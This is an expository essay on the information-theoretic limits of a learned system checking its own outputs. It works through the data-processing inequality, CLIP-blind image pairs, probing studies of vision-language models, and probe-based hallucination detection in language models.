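# Can a learned system check its own outputs for properties it does not represent?

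## What it means to check a property that is not represented

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use such models to answer questions, write code and draft plans, and also to judge the results. Often the same model writes the answer and judges it. How useful its judgement can be depends on the information the model has when it judges. Information theory, the mathematical study of how much one quantity reveals about another, sets a limit on that usefulness.

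A pipe bursts in a small village library one morning, and the staff lock the doors. That afternoon, a user asks a model with no internet connection whether the library is open, and the model answers that it is, until five. When the user asks it to double-check, the model goes over the question and the answer, reasons that village libraries usually open on weekday afternoons, and confirms. Nothing about the pipe appears in the question, in the answer or in anything the model learned in training, so a longer or more careful check would give the same result, whereas a phone call to the library would settle the question.

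The *property* in this example is that the answer is true. More generally, a property is anything that can be true or false of an output, such as that a plan reaches its goal or that a proof is valid. The *generator* is the system, or the part of it, that produces the output, and the *checker* is whatever judges whether the output has the property. Here one model is both, but a checker may also be another model or an ordinary program.

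A *representation* is the set of internal numbers, called activations, that a network computes from its input and uses in its later steps. The *source* is everything the checker uses to compute its verdict: activations, the prompt (the text the user supplies), the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the output itself, and any tool results. The library model does not represent the closure, meaning that its activations would all have been the same if the pipe had been intact.

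### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a property P is as likely to hold as to fail. Somebody who has to guess it faces one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. Now show them the source R. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over everything R might turn out to be, is the conditional entropy H(P|R). The drop from before to after is the mutual information:

I(P;R) = H(P) − H(P|R)

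It is zero when R reveals nothing about P. For a fair yes/no property it reaches one bit when R settles the question.

The checker computes a verdict V from R. It may also toss coins along the way, as language models do when they sample their words at random, provided the coins have nothing to do with P. Then V adds nothing about P for anyone who already has R. Mathematicians write this as P → R → V and call it a Markov chain. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that in any such chain

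I(P;V) ≤ I(P;R).

Xie's *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for an information theory course at Duke University, gives the standard proof, which takes a few lines. It uses the chain rule, by which the information two variables jointly reveal about P equals what the first reveals plus what the second adds. The rule applies to R and V in either order.

I(P;R,V) = I(P;R) + I(P;V|R)

I(P;R,V) = I(P;V) + I(P;R|V)

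The last term of the upper line is zero, because V adds no information about P beyond what R contains. The last term of the lower line cannot be negative. So I(P;R) = I(P;V) + I(P;R|V) ≥ I(P;V). The difference, I(P;R|V), is the information about P that the checker had in its source but did not pass on. This loss can be zero. For example, the number of heads is as good as the full list of tosses for estimating the bias of a coin.

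The proof holds however the checker works. A bigger network, a better prompt or a longer chain of reasoning changes the step from R to V but not I(P;R).

If two inputs produce the same R, a checker that computes a fixed function of R gives them the same verdict. If the property holds for only one of them, the checker gets one wrong, and training the checker can't fix this while R stays the same. Randomising doesn't help either. A checker that accepts both with probability q errs with probability 1 − q on the input that has the property and q on the one that lacks it, so the two error probabilities always add up to one. A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts an output lacking the property, has to reject both.

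### A reading that is wrong one time in five

Suppose a yes/no property P is equally likely to be true or false, and a reading R of P is wrong 20% of the time in either case. Before seeing R, the uncertainty about P is 1 bit. After seeing R, it is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.72 bits, so R provides about 0.28 bits of information about P.

Only four fixed rules can turn R into a yes/no verdict. Repeating R is right 80% of the time, reversing it is right 20% of the time, and always answering yes or always answering no is right half the time. A checker that picks among these rules at random has an accuracy between 20% and 80%, so no verdict computed from R can be right more than 80% of the time. Rereading R or reasoning about it at length does not raise this maximum, because the checker still has only R to work from.

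Three independent readings are another matter. Their majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which makes 89.6%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the source is now three readings, and together they carry about 0.59 bits. (The majority verdict keeps only about 0.52 of them. It drops the difference between a 3–0 vote, which is right 98% of the time, and a 2–1 vote, which is right only 80% of the time.)

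Voting over a model's answers works as a check only to the extent that their errors are independent. If a model is asked the same question three times and the mistake is in its weights, all three answers share the source of the error, so the vote is closer to one reading than to three. Voting can remove the noise that sampling added, but it can't correct a mistake in the weights or supply information missing from both the prompt and the weights.

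### What counts as the source

The inequality holds for any R that includes everything the checker uses. Its implications for a particular system therefore depend on what one counts as part of R, and much of the disagreement about self-checking is about what to include.

The narrowest place to look for a property is the activations of a single layer, which are the numbers that layer computes from earlier layers. If a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to read the property off that layer and it fails, that is evidence about that layer and that kind of probe. The failure shows a limit on the model's own ability to judge the property only if the information is missing from the layer, rather than encoded in too complex a way for the probe to read, and everything the model's verdict depends on has to pass through that layer.

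A wider choice of R includes the prompt, the weights and the output. This is the right choice for a model that judges its own answer with no new input, though it is easy to forget the weights. The blogger lydianottingham makes this point in a short defence of the inequality against supposed counterexamples. In one, from Pimentel and Cotterell, a random process with an unknown mean θ generates numbers, and a function makes them more useful by subtracting θ from each. The extra information comes from the function, which nobody can write down without θ. A trained network is a function of this kind, chosen using an enormous amount of data. A model that answers a factual question correctly therefore appears to violate the inequality if R is only the prompt, but not if R also includes the weights.

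For text, moving from the prompt to the activations makes less difference than one might expect. Decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of numbers, the state at the last token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all settings of the weights, two different prompts never produce the same last state.

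The proof uses the fact that, for any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing a setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Random initialisation therefore misses the set with probability one, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move the weights into it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions (different prompts with the same final state). The exceptions are models whose designers round their numbers coarsely (quantization) or engineer a collision, for instance by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings.

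The simple version of the theorem, about inputs with the same representation, therefore almost never applies to text prompts, because the last state retains everything that was in the prompt. But this result covers only what the prompt contains, and the prompt did not mention the burst pipe. The model's later steps also may not respond to a difference between two states. The tests counted two states as distinct if they were more than 10⁻⁶ apart, so even a very small difference was enough.

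The broadest definition of R also includes an environment, such as a web page the model fetches, the result of a test it runs, or a reply from a librarian. R then has no fixed boundary, and the limit on what the system can check changes as that boundary does.

### Computing cost and new inputs

The inequality leaves out two things, and most of the interesting cases turn on one or the other.

One obstacle is the difficulty of computing the property. The number 8051 determines whether it is prime (it is not, since it equals 83 × 97), so the source contains all the information about the property and the theorem imposes no limit. A checker that cannot divide still cannot work out the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues provide another example. Given the states at every position of a layer, their algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until one produces the observed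 state. The last state alone also determines the whole prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from this gap. Its first "seeming paradox" is the rule that deterministic processing cannot increase information, which it attributes partly to Claude Shannon's classical measure assuming observers with unlimited computing power. For example, a pseudorandom number generator's output is fully determined by a short program and a starting value, yet an observer with limited time cannot tell it from noise. The paper proposes a different quantity, epiplexity, for the structure that a limited observer can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information. The data-processing inequality still holds, since it is a theorem about Shannon's measure. It implies that a verdict will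 be poor if the source contains too little information, but not that the verdict will be good if the source contains plenty. Only some of that information may be usable, meaning that an observer with limited computing power can extract it.

The other omission is new input. Suppose the checker obtains an external signal E, information about the property that does not come from the generator. By the chain rule the new limit is

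I(P;R,E) = I(P;R) + I(P;E|R).

A signal is useful for checking a property only to the extent that it adds information about the property beyond what is already in the model's representation, R. It may add none. If a model writes a note, saves it to a file and reads the file back, it gains no new information, because the note's contents were already in R. A phone call to the library, however, adds nearly all the information needed for the check.

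### Two recent arguments of this form

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, use the inequality to argue against relying on language models for decisions such as pricing insurance or allocating capital. Their chain runs from a record to a description of it to a model's output. An insurer's record might include a loss triangle, a table showing how each year's claims grew as they aged. An analyst sums it up as "loss development was adverse". A reader with only that sentence can tell that development was adverse but can't answer questions about the figures in the table. They also cite experiments in which some people described wines and others tried to match the descriptions to the glasses. On the interpretation they adopt, even experienced tasters often did little better than chance.

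To get from missing bits to mistakes they use Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s that turns leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Suppose a question has m possible answers and the description leaves η bits of uncertainty about which is right. Then any model working from the description errs with probability at least

(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1).

With sixteen possible answers and three bits missing, the lower bound on the error rate is 2/3.91, so the model is wrong at least 51% of the time. The actual rate may be higher. If the three missing bits leave eight equally likely candidates, the best guess fails 87.5% of the time. The formula has no term for the model's size or the length of its reasoning, and the paper uses this to answer the claim that scaling will fix the problem.

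They state the formula for m of two or more, but at m = 2 it divides by log₂ 1, which is zero. That matters for checking, because a verdict is usually a yes or a no. Xie gives a form that still works there:

h₂(e) + e log₂(m − 1) ≥ H(P|R)

Here e is the error rate and h₂(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event that happens with probability e. For a yes/no property, the middle term is zero, which leaves h₂(e) ≥ H(P|R). If H(P|R) is the 0.72 bits from the noisy reading, e is at least 20%, the same limit that counting the four rules gave.

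The mathematics is sound apart from that slip. The weak point is the premise that the model meets the record only through descriptions, and the obvious objection is that one can put the record itself in the prompt. Vandeventer and colleagues discuss this and concede that it is "correct as far as it goes". They offer three replies:

- The model still brings to the data habits that it formed on prose.
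- Real records are too big. A mid-sized company's network produces a graph of logins with 10,000 to 100,000 machines and a million or more connections a day, and models use long prompts unevenly.
- Putting the record in the prompt restores only the missing information. It does not make the output reproducible, traceable to its source records or well calibrated (meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answer is right).

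These three replies may be good reasons to build other systems, but none of them is the original argument. Once the record is in the prompt, the chain from record to description to output no longer applies, and neither does the minimum error rate. The first reply is about information that is present but badly used, the second is mostly about limited space, and the third is about a different subject. The authors respond to tools in much the same way. They agree that a model can use a calculator for arithmetic and a database for lookup, but say that the tool is then doing the reasoning. All three authors are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, which develops the kind of system they recommend.

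*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the same theorem, the data-processing inequality, to generation. Let X be the prompt and Y the right output. The paper defines a reliability ceiling R\* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about Y that the prompt removes, and shows that no model's output can remove a larger share. The ceiling is a share of bits, not a success rate. In the noisy-reading example it would be 0.28, although the best verdict is right 80% of the time.

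Part of the shortfall is resolvable, meaning that a document, a clarification or another medical test exists that would supply what the prompt lacks. The rest is subjective, as when readers disagree about the quality of a poem and no fact settles the matter. Majumdar proves that added context, retrieval or tool use can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable part. If some of the shortfall is subjective, no fixed checker can be perfect, because there is no single truth for it to match.

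As evidence, Majumdar compares the leading models' scores on public benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks where these scores bunch together, the top scores are nearly perfect, while on most of the writing benchmarks they bunch well below the maximum. This is consistent with a ceiling, but it would also be consistent with five leading models that resemble one another, because the index of bunching measures only the spread among the top five scores, adjusted for the size of the test.

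A deeper problem is that Majumdar does not count the model's weights as part of the source. In this chain the internal state depends only on the prompt, and "missing world knowledge" belongs to a hidden context that the model never sees. Yet a model asked for the capital of France answers correctly, although "Paris" is nowhere in the prompt, because its weights encode the fact. Treating the fact as fixed, so that the question alone determines the answer, does not solve the problem, because every factual question with a definite answer then has a ceiling of one. The ceiling no longer separates facts the model learned from facts it never met. Counting the weights as part of the source restores that distinction.

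Majumdar also notes in an appendix that an answer which the prompt fully determines may still be intractable to compute.

### Four situations

When a checker approves a wrong answer, the trouble may lie in any of four places.

| Situation | Example | What would improve the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is absent | Nothing in the prompt, weights or output depends on whether the library is open, and the checker has no way to ask | Nothing done to the same source; the checker can only fall back on how often such answers are right, or decline to judge |
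| It is present but costly to compute | The prompt gives a very large number, which determines its own factors | More computing, or a better method |
| It is present but unused | The prompt gives a delivery date of 3 May, the answer has 5 May, and the model approves it | Different training or instructions, or a separate reader of the same source |
| It is obtainable from outside | The library has a telephone and the checker can call | The call |

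The boundaries between these situations are not always sharp. Whether information counts as hard to compute or as unused depends on how much computing one thinks a checker should do. The library example moves from absent to obtainable once someone gives the model a phone line, even though the model itself has not changed. One cannot tell from the verdict alone which situation produced it, since a confident, mistaken "yes" reads the same in all four. To tell them apart, one has to allow more computing, train a probe on the activations, or supply an outside signal, and see whether the verdicts improve.

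## Images that an encoder cannot tell apart

Most vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, chain three networks together. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers called embeddings. An adapter converts the embeddings into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives only these converted embeddings and the question. If the encoder computes the same embeddings for a picture of an open door and a picture of a closed one, the model gives the same answer for both, even when someone asks whether it is sure.

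Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different text prompts almost never collide in this way, but different pictures can. Many encoders accept only one size, such as 336 by 336 pixels, and software shrinks larger photographs to fit. There are far more possible large photographs than small ones, so many different photographs must shrink to the same pixels. Shrinking can erase the reading on a distant electricity meter before the encoder computes anything, and rechecking the shrunken picture cannot recover it.

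Most of the research is about a less clear-cut case, in which the encoder's numbers for two pictures are very close but not equal.

### CLIP-blind pairs

Many vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. Training moves each picture's embedding, a list of numbers treated as a vector, closer to the embedding of its caption. CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Web captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so CLIP's training does little to make the encoder record it.

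Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. For 150 of them, they identified the visible difference by hand and wrote a question about it, such as whether the dog faces left or right. Asking the question about both images in each pair gives 300 questions, and the test is known as MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns).

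People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Tong and colleagues asked the models each question separately and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%. Most models of the time scored below that, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models built on CLIP's encoder. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it, and GPT-4V still scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

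We should expect a system that can't tell the pictures apart to score below chance. The two pictures in a pair need opposite answers to the same question, so a system that gives both the same answer gets half the questions right but no pairs. The 25% chance score assumes a separate guess for each picture. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, later found that LLaVA-1.5 got 61.7% of questions and 25.3% of pairs right, which implies that it gave the same answer to both pictures in about 73% of the pairs.

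To find out whether the encoder was responsible, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the difficulties into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. They then tested CLIP on its own by having it match two pictures to two captions, with 15 pairs per pattern. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are built on CLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7 for each model. The largest encoder tested, with about 5 billion parameters, matched 33.3% of the pairs, compared with 19.3% for an OpenAI version with 428 million. Greater size and more training data helped with only two of the nine patterns.

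The correlation of 0.7 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with nine data points its 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.93. Some correlation would also appear if orientation and counting were hard for any network that learns from captions, whether or not the encoder had lost the detail.

### Adding a second encoder

The obvious repair is to give the language model features that distinguish the pictures. Tong and colleagues tried this by adding DINOv2's features to LLaVA in two ways. They first used a weighted sum of the two encoders' features. Answers to the visual questions improved as DINOv2's share rose to 75%, but the model followed instructions less well, and at 87.5% this ability dropped sharply. They then interleaved the two full sets of features, which improved the model's visual answers without weakening its ability to follow instructions.

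The second encoder works from the same picture, so it can only pass the language model more of the information already in that picture. Like any new input, it raises the limit on a verdict by however much information about the property its output adds to CLIP's.

DINOv2 should add a lot on MMVP, because the benchmark includes only pairs of images whose DINOv2 embeddings differ strongly. The search therefore could not have found pairs that neither encoder can tell apart, and adding DINOv2 would not help with those.

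The gain was still modest. Li and colleagues list the interleaved version as getting 31.3% of pairs right, compared with 25.3% for LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP alone. If missing detail in CLIP's output had been the main obstacle, the gain would probably have been larger.

### Why a self-report cannot reveal the gap

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, puts the underlying argument in terms of which inputs a system can separate, with no probabilities. Let f(s) be everything that a system perceives of an input s. For a vision-language model looking at a picture, f(s) is the encoder's output. Now group the inputs into cells, so that two inputs share a cell exactly when f is the same for both. This grouping is the system's partition. Mahran's lemma is that anything the system computes from its perceptions is constant on each cell. The proof takes one line:

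if f(s) = f(s′), then g(f(s)) = g(f(s′)) for every function g.

Random sampling does not get around this, since Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input.

It follows that if two inputs are in the same cell and no reply is correct for both, the system errs on at least one of them. The converse is false, because a system can distinguish two inputs and still answer both incorrectly.

Another corollary, which Mahran calls "no self-assessed ceiling", applies to self-reports such as "I can see this clearly". A self-report is also a function of f(s), so it is the same for any two inputs in a cell and cannot indicate that they differ. For example, if an open door and a closed door are in the same cell, f(s) is the same for both, just as it would be if one door were shown twice.

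A model whose training included records of its mistakes could still add "I am often wrong about which way things face" to every answer about orientation. The warning would be true and perhaps useful, but it would be the same for the dog facing left and the dog facing right, so it would not identify which answer was wrong.

The corollary also covers only inputs that arrive separately. Mahran notes that an input containing both pictures is a third input, and the original partition implies nothing about it. Showing both pictures may or may not help, depending on how the system is built. Many vision-language models encode each picture separately, and the language model then compares the results. If the encoder's numbers for the two pictures are exactly equal, the language model receives the same list twice and can't distinguish the pair from two copies of one picture. Pasting both pictures into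 one image avoids this, because the encoder then processes them together. If the numbers differ even slightly, the language model receives two different lists that it can compare.

### Similar embeddings are not identical

So it matters a lot whether CLIP-blind pairs really share a cell, and a similarity of 0.95 does not show that they do. Li and colleagues give the example of the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a cosine similarity of about 0.989. Subtracting the first number from the last gives 2 for one and −2 for the other, so a very simple function can separate them.

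They then looked for the same thing in real models, using What'sUp, a set of photographs in which only the position of an object changes, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. In one group of left/right pairs, the two pictures in a pair had an average similarity of 0.995. CLIP, which has to choose between two captions by similarity, was right for 49.0% of the pictures but for both pictures in only 1.9% of the pairs, because it chose the same caption for both about 94% of the time. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a frozen copy of the same image encoder, was right for 99.0% of the pictures and 98.1% of the pairs. The information that distinguishes left from right must therefore have been in what the encoder passed to LLaVA.

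To find out why CLIP couldn't use this information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on LLaVA's training data with the image encoder fixed, and also tried replacing its text encoder with a stronger one. CLIP's accuracy stayed near chance in both cases. They conclude that the problem is probably the matching score, a single cosine that can't express every way a caption may fit a picture.

CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 share an encoder, but they also differ in a way that the experiments do not isolate. CLIP's score uses one summary vector for the whole picture, while LLaVA-1.5 takes a separate vector for each patch. The dog's position should be easier to recover from the patch vectors than from the summary vector. The similarity that defines a CLIP-blind pair is between summary vectors, which the language model never receives. *Eyes Wide Shut?* therefore identified pairs that are hard for CLIP's own matching,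 but the differences within those pairs may still reach the language model. A later conference paper, *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, finds that the distribution of these similarities is not a reliable sign of a defect in CLIP's image embeddings.

LLaVA-1.5 still did badly on MMVP, and two further experiments by Li and colleagues offer evidence about why. In one, they changed only how the model picks its words. At each step they computed its scores for the next word with and without the picture, then added a multiple of the difference to give more weight to words that depend on the picture. This raised the result from 25.3% to 31.3% of pairs, a gain of nine pairs out of 150. Interleaving the second encoder's features also gave 31.3%. Both improvements are small, but changing how the model picks words needed no extra information from the picture.

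The other experiment used a looser criterion. A model passed a pair if it leaned further towards "open" for the open door than for the closed one, even if it answered "open" both times. Guessing would pass half the pairs. LLaVA-1.5 passed 73.3% and CLIP 64.0%, so even CLIP's summary vectors usually differ in the right direction. (The abstract describes this as giving the model both images, but the formula compares scores from separate runs.) The researchers could compare the two runs, but a model rechecking its answer about one picture has no run on the other picture to compare it with. So although the 73.3% is good evidence that the detail is present, the model might not be able to reach that score by looking again.

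### Detail that the language model does not use

Probes give a more direct test. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained them on the output of the encoder and of the adapter, and compared their accuracy with that of the model's written answers to the same questions. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 they found these accuracies:

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on adapter | Written answer | Guessing |
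| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% | 6.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% | 6.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

In the second row, the encoder's output is nearly enough to identify the breed, and most of that information remains after the adapter, but the written answers are usually wrong. Three other models showed the same pattern, with accuracy between 90% and 93% for encoder probes and between 12.5% and 24.5% for written answers. A larger language model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For the related model LLaVA-NEXT, going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of written answers on dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, compared with 91.0% for the encoder probe.

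However, a probe is trained on labelled examples of each breed, an advantage the language model lacks. A good probe therefore shows that the encoder separates the breeds, but not that the language model learned which of the encoder's numbers go with which name. Chandhok and colleagues think it mostly did not, and they attribute this to the stage of training in which LLaVA learned to connect pictures with language. Only 0.17% of the data in that stage concerned dog breeds.

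In the last row the order reverses, and they conclude that the encoder loses information about spatial arrangement. The data-processing inequality gives a reason to doubt this. The language model gets the picture only through the encoder, and a language model run without the picture scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing. Written answers computed from the encoder's output are right 63% of the time, so that output must support an accuracy of at least 63%. The probe, at 50.2%, missed some of the information there, probably because they averaged the embeddings over all the patches before training it, which blurs the information about where things are. Some spatial detail may still be missing from the encoder's output, but this probe can't show how much.

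Two other studies avoid the problem of labels by comparing a model's internal numbers directly, without training a classifier. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) compared the numbers that a language model stores for each image patch and uses when it generates text. In one task, the model must pick which of two paintings shares the style of a third. They averaged the stored numbers for each painting and chose the one whose average was closer to the third's. On 33.3% of the questions, this method was right and the model's own answer was wrong. The corresponding shares were 18.5% for judging which picture looks most similar and 7.5% for finding the same point on two objects.

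Overall accuracy is a fairer comparison than the 33.3%, since with two options a coin flip would also be right on half of the model's mistakes. Their figures imply that the stored numbers give the right style 81.1% of the time, against 53.8% for the model's own answers, barely better than guessing. For finding matching points, the difference is small, 41% against 36%.

*STATUS Bench* (2025), which tests whether models recognise the state an object is in, examines whether subtle visual differences are still present later in the computation. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the difference between two pictures was still present just before the last step in 73.76% of test cases.

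Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that whether a model uses such detail depends on whether the thing in the picture has a name. They showed models a shape in one picture and asked which of four shapes in a second picture matched it. With stars, circles and other familiar shapes, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, was right 97.3% of the time if it first reasoned in words. With random squiggles, it was right 29.0% of the time when it answered directly, and guessing would give 25%. A comparison of its internal numbers, at the layer where this worked best, picked the right squiggle 74.2% of the time.

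Reasoning in words did not help with the squiggles and sometimes made results worse. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 57.1% to 37.7% when prompted to think step by step, apparently because it invented descriptions and then matched those. This suggests that a check may be unreliable if it only has the model reason through its answer again in words.

Shahgir and colleagues then changed the training to see whether the gap would close. They taught Qwen3-VL-2B made-up names for the squiggles, without any practice at matching them, and its matching accuracy rose to 62.8% with random strings as names and 86.0% with ordinary words such as "cup" and "anchor". Training on the matching task itself worked better. After 1,000 pairs of pictures, the model matched 98.7% of new squiggles of similar complexity. It also matched 99.4% of small mazes, which look nothing like squiggles, up from 34.2%. It can't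 have learned names for mazes it had never seen, so it must have learned to compare shapes. This is the clearest evidence in the group that the detail was present but unused, because the extra training taught the model to make the comparison without adding detail to the new pictures.

### How well the models check their own answers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, had models judge their own answers, which none of the earlier experiments did. They tested six small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on 754 geometry problems with diagrams. Each model produced several answers to a problem. In one condition, the final answer was the most common one. In the other, the model reviewed the candidates and chose the one it judged best.

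Majority voting was more accurate than self-checking for four of the six models. For three of them, self-checking was even less accurate than the model's single default answer. The drop was largest for VLAA-Thinker-3B, whose default answers were right 44.2% of the time. Majority voting raised this to 46.4%, while self-checking lowered it to 27.5%.

Wu and colleagues also ran the self-check without the diagram. On the geometry problems, only two of the six models checked better that way, although the paper's introduction says that the models do so in general. For the other four, removing the diagram lowered the result by less than one percentage point, which is well within the noise for 754 problems, so the diagram made almost no difference to their checks. On problems like these, the models appear to check mostly by rereading the text. This finding may not carry over to larger systems or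 to tasks like noticing which way a dog faces, because these are small models from 2025 and they were choosing among written solutions in geometry.

Newer models do better on images but still fail on questions that people find easy. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected questions from students in October 2025 and chose ones that the leading chatbots of the time got wrong. On the questions that combine a picture with a written answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%, and no model got more than 60% on tasks such as counting objects in a picture. There are only about 43 of these picture questions, so a different sample could easily reverse the order of the two models. The selection also makes the test harder than everyday use, and newer models have come out since the results appeared in July 2026. Santelmo and colleagues found large improvements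 between successive generations of a model family. It is hard to establish where the remaining errors arise, because the companies behind the strongest models do not let outsiders train probes on their encoders.

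## False facts recalled in the same way as true ones

A language model answers a question about somebody's father from its weights, not from a picture whose detail it could lose. Most of what it can use to check the answer also comes from its weights. Training rewards the model for predicting text, not for separating true statements from false ones, so only experiments can settle whether its activations differ between the two. If they do, a probe could use the difference to detect hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that the model presents as fact.

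### Early evidence that models mark falsehoods

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models with up to 52 billion parameters answer questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, then showed each model one of its answers and asked whether it was true. The probability the model gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones, and the separation was better in larger models. It also improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

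Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This worked well on the kinds of question used in training and partly carried over to other kinds, though the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on those. A model might only have been learning which questions are hard for everyone, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, but the effect was small.

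Other researchers trained probes on the activations. Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (2023) learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. CCS, from Burns and colleagues (2022), needs no labels because it pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two statements probabilities adding up to one.

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) compares both with its own method, IRIS. IRIS prompts the model to reason about whether a statement is correct, then trains a probe on the activations at the end of that reasoning, using the model's stated confidence in place of labels. All the results below come from one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The True-False collection contains mostly short statements about subjects such as animals and cities, while HELM contains text that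 language models wrote to continue Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Labels used in training | Accuracy on True-False | Accuracy on HELM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model directly | None | 85.4% | 60.2% |
| CCS | None | 63.2% | 56.8% |
| IRIS | The model's own confidence | 90.4% | 68.4% |
| SAPLMA | True labels | 89.7% | 73.6% |
| IRIS's activations | True labels | 91.3% | 77.8% |

The last two rows differ only in where the probe reads. Reading after the model has reasoned about the statement, rather than from the statement alone, added 1.6 points on one collection and 4.2 on the other. Reasoning may put what the weights contain into a form that a small probe can extract, although it adds no new facts about the world.

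Every method did much worse on HELM than on True-False. A probe that works on a list of short factual statements may therefore miss many of the errors that models make when they write.

### Two kinds of false answer

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The right answer is Honolulu, but the model's training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. Suppose the model also gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use these examples in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* to argue that the two errors arise differently. In the first, which they call an associated hallucination, the network recalls a real association by the same process it uses to recall a true fact, but applies it to the wrong question. In the second, an unassociated hallucination, the network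 guesses, and the name has little influence on the guess.

(For their matching true statement they have Obama studying in Chicago. In fact he taught law there and took his degrees in New York and Massachusetts, so the slip is a fair example of an associated error.)

To test the idea, the researchers took 12,293 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and put them to two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each question asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers then blocked attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a transformer) from the tokens of the person's name, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406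 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then traced the computation through the network. For a true fact, the early layers build a description of the person at the name's tokens, the middle layers carry it to the last token, and the upper layers extract the answer. Associated errors went through the same steps. By layer 25, the activations for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, and those for associated errors had spread just as far apart. The activations for unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5, because they contained less information about the particular person.

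Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this resemblance follows from the sorting, since an error counts as associated only if blocking the name has a large effect. Associated errors also behaved like correct answers in a separate test, which corrupted the activations at the name or at the last token. The sorting uses only one number per answer, so a probe could still find a difference elsewhere in the activations.

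The probes found little difference between errors and correct answers. The table gives LLaMA's results as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
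| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The top three rows come from probes trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, while the other two each use a single number that requires no access to the network's internals. Those two numbers were no use for detecting associated errors. Agreement among five sampled answers did slightly better, at 0.62. Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.63 and 0.92 for activations at the last token.

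Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA's mistakes, but they were more common for well-known people. Among the people with the most page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. If a filter removed every unassociated error and nothing else, 21% of the remaining answers about these people would still be wrong.

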